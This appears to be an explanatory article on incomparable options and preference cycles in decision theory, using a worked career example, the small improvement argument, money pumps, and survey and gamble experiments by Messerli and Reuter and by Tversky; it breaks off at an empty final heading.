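# Incomparable options and the risks of ranking them on a single scale

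## Preferences, scores and options that cannot be ranked

In decision theory and economics, two options are incomparable for a person who prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. The usual example is a choice between careers. Someone may know the salary, hours and daily work of a lawyer and of a musician, and still neither prefer one career nor think the two equally good. Much of the formal theory of choice excludes such pairs, because it assigns each option a single number, which economists call its utility, and assumes that a rational person takes the option with the highest number.

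Single numbers are common in practice too. Cost-benefit analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it, values every aspect of a decision in money and adds up the amounts. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, fit numerical utilities to people's comparisons of foods, room temperatures or ways to travel, and note that developers train large language models on human feedback with similar techniques. But a person may be unable to compare A with B, or B with C, and still prefer A to C, whereas giving each of those pairs equal scores would make A and C tied. Scoring every option when some are incomparable therefore adds preferences or ties that the person never had.

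In the nineteenth century, most economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and said that a person preferred whatever yielded more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and argued that economists should only judge whether one option was better or worse than another. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a way of recording it. On that view, whether a person has a utility function depends on what their preferences are like.

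### The basic terms

A person strictly prefers A to B when they rank A above B, which rules out also ranking B above A. A person is indifferent between A and B when they rank the two as exactly equal. If two jobs are exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as an extra dollar for someone who cares about dollars, makes that job the preferred one. A person's preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the person either strictly prefers one or is indifferent, so a single incomparable pair makes them incomplete.

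A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Strict preference, indifference and incomparability are separate relations, so some of them may be transitive while others are not.

A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 case in which an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it brings more prestige for slightly less money. The academic prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays much more. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone, by their own preferences, to pay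 for what they could have kept for free. If a dean charges this academic $20 per swap, three swaps return the academic to the original contract with $60 less.

A score is a single real number given to each option, with higher numbers for better options. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as scores of 1, 10 and 500.

Writers on this subject use different terms. Gustafsson calls an incomparable pair a "preferential gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" when neither of two things is better and they are not equally good, and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive value relation at all. The philosopher Ruth Chang needs that distinction because she holds that two incommensurable things can still be comparable by being "on a par", a fourth relation beside better,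 worse and equal. "Incomparable" in the plain sense of neither preferred nor equal also covers Chang's cases. Benavoli and Azzimonti, following a standard textbook definition, call a person indifferent whenever they prefer neither option. This definition gives ties and incomparable pairs the same name, which causes much of the confusion in the field.

### Five careers

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the career example well known by describing a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. To put numbers on a choice like this, suppose that someone rates five careers from 0 to 10 on pay and on fulfilment, then has to decide how much weight to give pay, with the remainder going to fulfilment. They think a weight on pay below 0.4 would neglect money and one above 0.7 would overrate it, but they find every weight in between acceptable, so these are their permissible weights.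 They prefer one career to another when its weighted score is higher at every permissible weight.

| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Better-paid law | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.85 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Teaching | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Part-time music | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

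Comparing two careers only requires checking their scores at the two ends of the range of weights. The gap between the scores changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so a career that scores higher at both 0.4 and 0.7 also scores higher at every weight in between.

Music scores 6.4 and Law 5.0 when pay has its lowest weight, but Law scores 6.5 and Music 5.2 when pay has its highest. The two careers score the same when pay has a weight of 5/9, or about 0.56. Neither career scores higher across the whole range of weights, so the chooser prefers neither.

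Law and Music are not equal either. Better-paid law is the same work rated half a point higher on pay, and the chooser prefers it to Law at every weight. If Law and Music were equal, Better-paid law would therefore beat Music. But Music still leads it by 6.4 to 5.2 at the lower end of the weight range and trails it by 6.85 to 5.2 at the upper end. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats insensitivity to small improvements as a defining feature of incomparability. In this example even a large raise makes no difference, because a legal career with fulfilment at 3 would need a pay rating above 11.5 to beat Music at every permissible weight, and the scale stops at 10.

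Law is incomparable with Music, and Music is incomparable with Better-paid law, but the chooser ranks Better-paid law above Law, so incomparability is not transitive. It is also common here, since the chooser ranks only two of the ten possible pairs among the five careers: Better-paid law above Law, and Music above Part-time music.

### Why no score fits

Suppose that some score u recorded these preferences, with a higher number for the preferred option in each ranked pair and equal numbers for exactly the unranked pairs.

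1. Law and Music are unranked, so u(Law) = u(Music).
2. Music and Better-paid law are unranked, so u(Music) = u(Better-paid law).
3. Then u(Law) = u(Better-paid law), but the chooser prefers Better-paid law to Law, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof needs only one option that beats another and a third that is unranked with both, so it does not depend on the ratings or the range of weights. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, call an option maximal if the chooser prefers no other available option to it. They use the same pattern to show that no single function can give its highest score to exactly the maximal options on every menu. Both careers are maximal on a menu of Law and Music, and both are maximal on a menu of Music and Better-paid law, so the same equalities follow.

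For a finite list of options, a score with u(x) > u(y) precisely when the person prefers x to y exists if and only if strict preference is asymmetric and "negatively transitive". Benavoli and Azzimonti take this condition from the economist David Kreps. Negative transitivity means that if x is not better than z, and z is not better than y, then x is not better than y. Given asymmetry, this is equivalent to requiring that strict preference be transitive and that the relation "neither is preferred" be transitive too. The careers meet the first requirement but fail the second, and they fail it only when all three are considered together.

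When the condition holds, the number of options that each option beats is a suitable score. If x beats y, then x beats y as well as everything that y beats, so x gets the higher score. If neither beats the other, the condition guarantees that they beat the same options, so their scores are equal. The same method fails for the careers. Better-paid law and Music each beat one career and score 1, while the other three score 0. This places Music above Law, a preference that the chooser does not have.

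With infinitely many options, ranking every pair without cycles no longer guarantees that a score exists. For example, someone might always prefer higher pay and compare fulfilment only between careers with identical pay, where both ratings can take any value between 0 and 1. No score can represent this ranking. At each level of pay, the scores from the least to the most fulfilling career would span an interval, and the intervals for different levels of pay could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more levels of pay than fractions.

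A weaker requirement is that the score give equal numbers to true ties and a higher number to the preferred option, with no restriction on unranked pairs. Economists call such a score a Richter-Peleg representation. Gorno and Monteiro prove that one exists for a finite list of options as long as no chain of "at least as good as" steps that includes a strict preference returns to its start. The careers meet this condition, and the weighted sum at 0.5 is one such score. It preserves both of the chooser's preferences, but it also ranks five pairs that the chooser leaves unranked, including Music above Better-paid law, and ties Law, Teaching and Part-time music at 5.5.

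Someone who sees only those numbers cannot work out the preferences behind them. Law and Teaching have the same score, but as Gorno and Monteiro point out about all scores of this type, equal values are consistent with either a tie or an incomparable pair. Economists deal with this by keeping a whole family of scores and counting one option as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every one. The chooser's range of weights works in much the same way. The drawback is that there is no longer a single number to maximise.

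### Sugar in the coffee

A similar pattern can arise even when the options are of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened cannot taste a single grain, and so has no preference between neighbouring cups, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

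To model cases like this, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1956) dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* gives axioms for the resulting preferences, which he called semiorders. Each option still has a utility score, u, but people cannot discriminate perfectly between scores. In the simplest version, a person prefers x to y only when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold, the just noticeable difference. Luce also let the threshold vary with the level of utility.

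Coarse perception makes indistinguishability intransitive only when it is also unreliable. The robot in *Intransitivity and Vagueness* measures sweetness with a sensor that reads 0 for cups with 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for cups with 10 to 19, and so on. If the sensor is reliable, indistinguishability is transitive, and the robot can tell a cup with 9 grains from one with 10. But suppose the sensor sometimes errs by a step, so that a cup with 12 grains occasionally gives a reading of 0. The robot can then reasonably treat readings that differ by one as possibly coming from the same coffee. Readings of 0 and 1 now count as indistinguishable, as do readings of 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 remain distinct.

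The coffee drinker and the career chooser have the same three-item pattern, and from three items alone an observer could not tell them apart. Law, Music and Better-paid law would fit a semiorder with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1.5. Part-time music shows the difference. Suppose that some score and some threshold did fit the careers. Better-paid law would exceed Law by more than the threshold, and Music would exceed Part-time music by more than the threshold. Add the two inequalities and rearrange them:

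[u(Better-paid law) − u(Part-time music)] + [u(Music) − u(Law)] > 2 × threshold

At least one bracket must then exceed the threshold, so the chooser would have to prefer Better-paid law to Part-time music, or Music to Law, but they have neither preference. Giving each career an interval of values instead of one number does not help, because preferences based on intervals must satisfy the same rule about two ranked pairs.

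The cups of coffee differ in only one quantity, sugar, but the drinker cannot taste the small differences. A laboratory scale would put all 1,000 cups in order. More precise ratings would not help the career chooser, who has already read every rating correctly but has no rate of exchange between pay and fulfilment. A large enough difference in sugar always becomes noticeable, whereas no salary on the scale makes the legal career rank above Music.

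Whether a score is possible also depends on how we classify the unnoticed differences. Luce's theory treats the drinker as indifferent between neighbouring cups. Even a Richter-Peleg score must give indifferent options equal numbers, so all 1,000 cups would share one number, although the drinker prefers the first to the last. If neighbouring cups count as unranked instead, a Richter-Peleg score exists, since cups with fewer grains can get higher numbers. Gorno and Monteiro point out that, for semiorders in general, unranked pairs need not create the cycle that a chain of ties would.

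### Unranked pairs, ties and cycles

An unranked pair is easy to mistake for a tie because a person may pick either option in both cases. Two careers tie only if they score the same at every permissible weight. With two attributes and a range of permissible weights, that happens only when their ratings are identical. Law and Teaching both score 5.5 at a weight of 0.5, so they tie for someone who accepts only that weight. That person would choose Law after even the smallest raise, while someone who accepts the wider range of weights would still have no preference.

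The academic with three contracts has a definite preference in every pair, but the three preferences form a cycle. Not even a Richter-Peleg score exists for them, because each contract would need a higher number than the next, and the last a higher number than the first. Incomparability leaves some pairs unranked but does not create this conflict.

Observers can mistake incomparability for cyclic preferences. Suppose someone choosing a career picks Law over Music one day and Music over Better-paid law on another. Neither choice goes against their preferences, because they have no preference between Music and either law career. Offered Law or Better-paid law, they take the higher salary. An observer who recorded each choice as a strict preference would have recorded a cycle, though the chooser's preferences contain none.

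A pair can also be unranked for more than one reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that further thought or information would fill in just one way, those that could be filled in several ways, and those that nothing would fill. Its example of the last kind is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Some philosophers doubt that gaps of this kind exist. They argue either that one option is better or the two are equal and people do not know which, or that the word "better" is too vague to settle it. The career chooser's practical position is the same on all these views as long as the range of weights stays open. A month of reflection might narrow it from 0.4–0.7 to 0.6–0.7, and Better-paid law would then beat Music at every remaining weight.

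People often have to choose before that happens, and a rule that chooses on someone's behalf usually needs a number right away. Among the five careers, Music comes first at a weight of 0.5, but Better-paid law comes first at 0.6, by 6.3 to 5.6, and the chooser has no view on which weight is right. Picking one anyway raises the questions of whether a single score opens the chooser to exploitation and whether it makes their choices arbitrary.

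## Testing whether two options are equal or incomparable

We can also use the small improvement argument to test whether two options are equal or incomparable, by improving one of them slightly and seeing whether the chooser now prefers it to the other.

Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates the test with a dessert. A diner tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. The diner then adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it taste better than before, and compares it with the sorbet again. If neither is tastier even now, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. The procedure has four steps:

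1. Settle what the comparison is about, such as taste, and keep to it throughout.
2. Ask whether the chooser prefers A or B, and go on only if they prefer neither.
3. Improve A slightly, and check that the chooser prefers the improved version to A.
4. Ask whether the chooser prefers the improved version to B. If not, A and B are not equal.

The first step matters because some versions of the test add a dollar or a beach holiday to one option, which may be irrelevant to the original comparison. A diner offered a dollar to choose the pie might take it without finding it any tastier. In the career example, Law and Music pass all four steps, with Better-paid law as the improved version.

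The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 used small improvements to tell preference from indifference, but did not argue from them that some options are incomparable. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa made that argument in 1974. In his example, quoted in Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, a woman has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. She still has none when the offer rises to $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. In 1986 Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to the careers of lawyer and clarinettist. He held that two options are incomparable if neither is better and a third could be better than one of them but not the other. Chang accepts that such options are not equal, but uses the test as the first step in arguing that they are "on a par" rather than incomparable.

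### Improvements, worsenings and neutral changes

In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) consider slightly improving an option, making it slightly worse, and replacing it with a different version that is exactly as good. In each case the chooser starts with no preference between Law and Music, but the conclusion that the two are unranked depends on a different form of transitivity.

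| Change to Law | Answers that count as a positive result | Form of transitivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | The new version is preferred to Law but not to Music | Whatever is preferred to one of two equal options is preferred to the other |
| Slightly worse | Law is preferred to the new version, but Music is not | If one of two equal options is preferred to something, so is the other |
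| Neutral | The new version is equal to Law, but the chooser ranks it above or below Music | Two options that are each equal to a third are equal to one another |

For the neutral case, they imagine a music lover who has no preference between a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She regards Dylan's first and second Amsterdam concerts as equal, but she prefers the second to the opera because of one song. The first concert and the opera therefore can't be equal, because then the second concert and the opera would be equal too. This version is hard to use in practice because the tester must already know that the two concerts are equal and not just unranked.

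Van Hees and colleagues prove that each form of transitivity is exactly what its version of the test requires. They also give a weaker argument, which shows that at least one pair among the three options is unranked, but not which one. This argument relies on a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which rules out circular chains containing a strict preference. The same condition guarantees a Richter-Peleg score for a finite list of options.

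The weaker argument shows that the chooser's ranking is incomplete even if Law and Music are equal. In that case, Law is at least as good as Music. If Music were also at least as good as Better-paid law, these two preferences would form a cycle with the chooser's strict preference for Better-paid law over Law, which the condition forbids. So Music is not at least as good as Better-paid law. The chooser does not prefer Better-paid law to Music either, so those two must be unranked.

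### The reverse argument

The test shows incompleteness only if transitivity holds. Someone more confident that preferences must be complete can turn the argument around, as Raleigh shows:

1. The chooser prefers neither Law nor Music, so by completeness the two are equal.
2. The chooser prefers Better-paid law to Law.
3. If preferences were transitive, the chooser would therefore prefer Better-paid law to Music.
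4. The chooser does not, so their preferences are not transitive.

The answers are the same in both arguments and cannot show which assumption to drop. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, offer a version of the original argument that they say does not need transitivity. They reason that if Law and Music are equal, one can replace the other in any comparison, and the contradiction follows by logic alone. Raleigh replies that two equally good careers are still different careers. Assuming that they are interchangeable in comparisons with a third option already assumes the disputed form of transitivity.

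The legal philosopher Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that neither career is better and that a raise makes no difference. They should say only that they are uncertain how the careers compare. This view keeps both completeness and transitivity, but it treats a very common set of answers as a mistake.

Keeping completeness and giving up transitivity is worse for a single score. As with the cups of coffee, a Richter-Peleg score exists if the two pairs are unranked, but not if they are ties.

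### Reasons for giving up one assumption or the other

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) points out that the classic version applies only to cycles of strict preference, whereas the reverse argument leaves one strict preference and two ties. Gustafsson extended the money pump to such cases in 2010 by replacing the options with lotteries. For example, suppose that three agencies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, assign careers according to the colour of a ball, and that a single draw decides what all three offer.

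| Agency | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Better-paid law | Law | Music |
| Birch | Law | Music | Better-paid law |
| Cedar | Music | Better-paid law | Law |

Someone who regards Music as equal to both law careers should prefer Ash to Birch, because Ash offers a better career if the ball is red and an equally good one otherwise. By the same reasoning, they should prefer Birch to Cedar because of the blue ball, and Cedar to Ash because of the white ball. These preferences form a cycle, so an agent could charge the person for each switch. If the careers are unranked instead, the reasoning fails, because Ash's offer is no longer at least as good as Birch's for every colour.

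Raleigh objects that money pumps for transitivity assume completeness, so they cannot show that we should keep transitivity rather than completeness. But anyone who uses the reverse argument has already accepted completeness, so it is fair to assume it when arguing against them. A better reply is that a person who foresees the whole series of offers can refuse to trade, although Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump in 2020 to get around this. Other money pumps target incomplete preferences, but Raleigh reports the objection that these show only that such preferences permit a series of trades ending in a loss, not that they require it. Gustafsson has since defended money pumps for both completeness and transitivity.

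Critics of transitivity cite long series of barely different options, like the cups of coffee, and cases in which different features matter in different comparisons. For example, someone might weigh salary heavily when choosing between two law firms but hardly at all when choosing between law and music. Defenders of completeness point out that economists who infer preferences from choices need it, since a person who must choose always ends up with something. Critics answer that this assumes the point in dispute, that every choice reveals a preference or a tie. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, even as an ideal, and Raleigh leans weakly the same way.

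Van Hees and colleagues compare what each kind of chooser can do. Someone who regards some options as equal, but whose preferences aren't transitive, can still find a best option among the three careers, meaning one at least as good as each of the others. Both Music and Better-paid law qualify. But that person may be open to exploitation, while someone with unranked pairs who meets Suzumura's condition has no cycle containing a strict preference. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that a positive test may be a problem for rational choice only if the chooser's preferences are complete. Their argument is persuasive about trades between options that the person ranks or regards as equal, but Suzumura's condition doesn't limit swaps between unranked options.

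### Explanations of a positive result

Philosophers who accept the chooser's answers still disagree about how Law and Music are related. On Raz's view, neither career is better, they are not equal, and no other comparative relation holds between them. If he is right, scoring them on a single scale imposes a comparison that does not exist, and whoever set the weights entirely determines their order.

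Chang finds it hard to see how anyone could choose rationally on Raz's account. People choose between careers for reasons, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one, which is odd if the two are incomparable. Flipping a coin makes sense between equal options because the reasons are balanced, but with incomparable options there is no overall verdict to justify a coin toss. Raz thinks a person can still choose rationally between such options, for instance by taking a pear instead of a banana because they want it. Chang answers that if wanting the pear is relevant, it should have counted in the comparison from the beginning, and the pear would then have been better.

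Chang therefore proposes parity as a fourth relation. When one dessert is tastier than another, the difference between them has a size and favours one of them. When two desserts are equally tasty, the difference is zero. The sorbet is tart and cold and the pie is sweet and warm, so they differ a good deal in taste, but the difference favours neither, and they are on a par. Numbers cannot represent this, because whenever two numbers differ, one is higher. A single score can only show parity as a tie or a ranking.

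Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, sets out the case for parity in three parts: the small improvement test, which shows that none of the three standard relations holds; an argument that the options are still comparable; and an argument that vagueness does not explain the result. To show comparability, Chang starts with a talentless composer, who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo, and improves the composer in small steps until reaching Mozart. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". It resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must still be a heap. Elson's objection does not affect the small improvement test, but it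 weakens the step from "not equal" to "comparable in a fourth way".

John Broome and others think that the word "better" is vague. Just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, there may be no exact rate at which pay makes up for fulfilment. In the career example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 would be an acceptable way of making "better" precise. At each of these weights, Law is better than Music, worse or equal, but which one depends on the weight. A single score is then one acceptable reading among many, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the only one. Chang objects that if this were right, the chooser could rationally settle the matter however they liked, and the choice would no longer be hard.

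Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, similarly distinguishes two accounts of preferences. On one, the person choosing between law and the clarinet has incomplete preferences; on the other, the preferences are complete, but it is indeterminate what they are. Gustafsson argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. If preferences are complete, transitive and indeterminate, each way of making them precise gives its own set of scores to a finite list of options, though nothing determines which set is the person's.

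The last explanation is ignorance, meaning that one career is better or they are exactly equal, but the chooser does not know which. If so, there is a correct score, and a wrong guess at the weights is a factual error that better information might correct. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons. A diner whose palate is working normally can hardly be wrong, beyond a small margin of error, about which dessert tastes better to them. Someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches may likewise know how bad each feels and still judge that neither is worse. Her reply works well for tastes and pains, but choosing a career also requires predicting decades of work, so ignorance could explain some judgments that neither career is better.

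### An experiment with hard and easy comparisons

Messerli and Reuter tested whether ordinary people give the answers philosophers expect. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person either a hard comparison or an easy one. In the first study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 compared careers at two similar law firms. Participants could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They answered again after one legal career gained two extra days of holiday, then compared that career with and without the extra days.

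Most people treated the two kinds of comparison differently. Of those who at first had no preference between the law firms, 84.7% chose the firm with the extra holiday, and only 9.8% still had no preference. Of those who at first had no preference between law and art, 78.6% still had none after the improvement. A second study used going out with friends or doing sports as the hard case and two fitness clubs as the easy case, with an extra dollar as the improvement. Of those with no initial preference, 60.0% still had none in the hard case, while 77.4% chose the improved club in the easy one. The differences were statistically significant in both studies.

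The last question checked whether people noticed and valued the improvement. Of the participants who had twice answered "neither better nor worse" in the hard cases, 60.6% said the extra holiday made the legal career better, and 70.8% said the extra dollar made going out with friends better. Only the second figure was significantly above chance. Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, but they mean negative transitivity, which the career chooser also violates. The experiment therefore does not show that people's preferences are cyclic or irrational.

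These majorities are also drawn from only some of the participants. In the first study, 42 of the 99 people in the hard case began with no preference. Of those, 33 still had none after the legal career was improved, and 20 of the 33 preferred the improved legal career to the original. About a fifth of all the participants given that comparison therefore showed the full pattern. This is good evidence that some people make such judgments, and Messerli and Reuter see it as counting against Regan's view that every pair is ranked or equal. But Regan's claim is about what rational people are justified in judging, which a survey cannot refute.

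A third study asked whether the options in hard cases are strictly incomparable or only roughly equal. Of 155 people, 71 had no preference between law and architecture. They said how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to choose one of the careers, and the average was 9.14. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would be choosing the holiday itself, so those who valued holidays more should need fewer days. They found almost no correlation between how much people valued holidays and how many days they needed (r = −0.07), and took this to favour rough equality or parity. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of careers and the scale ran from 0 to 21 days, so people whom no amount of holiday would persuade could not say so. It also does not count against incomparability in the sense of "neither preferred nor equal", since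 a large enough improvement to one option can create a preference in that case too.

### When the test misleads

The result is uninformative if the chooser does not notice or care about the improvement. Some participants in the experiment did not think that two days of holiday made a legal career better. Messerli and Reuter suggest that the incentive may have been too small, or that people were not paying attention and repeated their earlier answer. These participants would give the same answers even if law and art were exactly equal. The procedure therefore includes a direct comparison of the option with its improved version, and Chang recommends adding a second dollop of cream and some cinnamon if the first leaves any doubt.

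Even a noticeable improvement can mislead if the chooser cannot detect small differences. For example, a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar might detect only differences of more than 20 grains, and so have no preference between cups with 50 and 60 grains. If 25 grains are removed from the sweeter cup, the drinker prefers it to the original. But it now has 35 grains, only 15 fewer than the other cup, so the drinker still has no preference between those two. The test then indicates that the original cups are incomparable, even though all the cups can be ranked by how much sugar they contain.

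The remedy is to improve the option twice, each time by enough for the chooser to notice. In Luce's simplest model, with one fixed threshold, two noticeable improvements add up to more than twice the threshold. The original options differed by no more than one threshold, so the twice-improved option must be noticeably better than the other. With two improvements of 25 grains, the cup that was sweeter ends up with 10 grains against the other's 50, and the drinker prefers it. Law passes this stricter test, because two raises of half a point bring its pay rating to 9 and the chooser still does not prefer it to Music.

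Larger improvements carry the opposite risk of making incomparable options look equal. Suppose the chooser accepts only weights on pay between 0.55 and 0.56. Law and Music are still unranked, because Music leads by 5.80 to 5.75 at one end of that range and Law leads by 5.80 to 5.76 at the other. Raising Law's pay by half a point makes Law better at every permissible weight, just as it would if the two had been equal. A raise of 0.05 would have left them unranked. So when the improved option wins, the original pair may have been equal or only nearly equal.

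Uncertainty is harder to rule out. Messerli and Reuter argue that people know well enough what sport and evenings with friends are like, and that it is implausible that most of them would still be unable to identify their own preferences when offered an incentive. But someone unsure whether an evening with friends is worth $50 more or $50 less to them than an hour of sport will be just as unsure after an extra dollar. This person may answer "neither better nor worse", as may someone who is sure that neither is better. Asking separately about "equal", "unable to rank" and "don't know" would help, as would repeating the question after the chooser has tried both activities for a month. If the chooser then settles on one activity, the original difficulty was at least partly ignorance. If not, the chooser may have no ranking to discover, or may need more than a month to discover it.

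## Checking comparisons for cycles

If a chooser's preferences form a cycle, as the academic's did over the three contracts, any scores given to the options will contradict at least one of those preferences.

It is best to check for cycles before fitting a score, because fitting methods return numbers even when the comparisons conflict. This includes the methods developers use to train language models on people's comparisons. If three options each win one comparison and lose one, a method that treats all comparisons alike gives them the same score, so the cycle looks like a three-way tie.

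### Drawing the preference graph

A drawing with one point for each option makes cycles easy to find:

1. Mark a point for each option, using a single point for options that the chooser regards as exactly equal.
2. For each strict preference, draw an arrow from the preferred option to the other. Draw nothing between unranked options.
3. Cross out every point that has no arrow leading to it, along with the arrows that leave it.
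4. Repeat step 3 until you can cross out nothing more.

If every point gets crossed out, the comparisons contain no cycle, and the order in which the points were crossed out gives a ranking that keeps all the chooser's preferences. If some points remain, each has an arrow leading to it from another remaining point, so following the arrows backwards must eventually lead to a point already visited, which completes a cycle.

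The five careers have only two arrows between them, one from Better-paid law to Law and one from Music to Part-time music. Each round removes the careers with no incoming arrow. The first removes Better-paid law, Music and Teaching, and the second removes Law and Part-time music. No careers remain, so there is no cycle.

When the chooser strictly ranks every pair, checking the options three at a time is enough, because any longer loop contains a loop of three. This shortcut can fail if some pairs are unranked. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, without ranking A against C or B against D. These four options form a loop that checking three at a time would miss.

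### Three options and three verdicts

Suppose that a chooser rates three options on three attributes, and prefers whichever option has the higher rating on more of them.

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Y beats X on the first and second attributes, Z beats Y on the first and third, and X beats Z on the second and third. The arrows form a cycle from Z to Y to X and back to Z. Every option has one arrow coming in and one going out, so none can be crossed out.

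Other rules give different results on the same ratings. No option rates at least as high as another on every attribute and higher on one, so dominance leaves all three pairs unranked. Adding up the ratings with equal weights gives a three-way tie at 6. If X's third rating rises to 3.5, X has the highest sum, but dominance still ranks no pair and counting attributes still produces a cycle. The cycle arises because the count includes only which option leads on each attribute, not by how much.

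The career chooser's rule cannot produce a cycle. If Y beats X and Z beats Y at every permissible weight, then Z also beats X at every permissible weight.

A chooser who withdraws only one judgment from a cycle in effect reverses that judgment. Suppose they withdraw the preference for X over Z but still prefer Z to Y and Y to X. Transitivity then requires them to prefer Z to X. To leave X and Z unranked, they must also withdraw at least one of the other two preferences.

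The same pattern occurs in voting, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox. If each attribute is a voter, the first voter ranks the options Z, Y, X, the second ranks them Y, X, Z, and the third ranks them X, Z, Y. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May raised the possibility that one person's preferences could form such cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) credit May with the ideas that the psychologist Tversky later developed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky proposed that cycles can arise when people compare options one attribute at a time. He counted May's study among several early experiments that had found no significant violation of transitivity.

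### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's introductory example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer therefore picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the gap exceeds 3 points, and the more experienced one otherwise. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of IQ.

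To see whether people choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles, each offering a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing a and e.

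Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and kept the eight who showed it. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times and were not allowed to answer that they had no preference. He counted a gamble as preferred if a person chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had cycles, and the cycles of five were statistically significant in his analysis. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

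Because participants were screened, these numbers do not measure how common cycles are. The pattern also depended on the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when the chances were further apart and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

In a second study, students chose between college applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the 15 of 36 students who had shown the expected pattern. About 31% of their sets of three choices formed cycles, compared with the 20% he estimated for people with transitive preferences and some random variation. None of the 15 had realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it.

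Tversky also proved that cycles can occur even when people take small differences into account. Suppose someone compares two options attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. With three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if how much a difference counts is proportional to its size on that attribute's subjective scale. In that case, the method gives the same ranking as scoring each option separately and comparing the totals. If doubling a difference makes it count for more or less than twice as much, cycles can occur.

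### Changing rankings or true cycles

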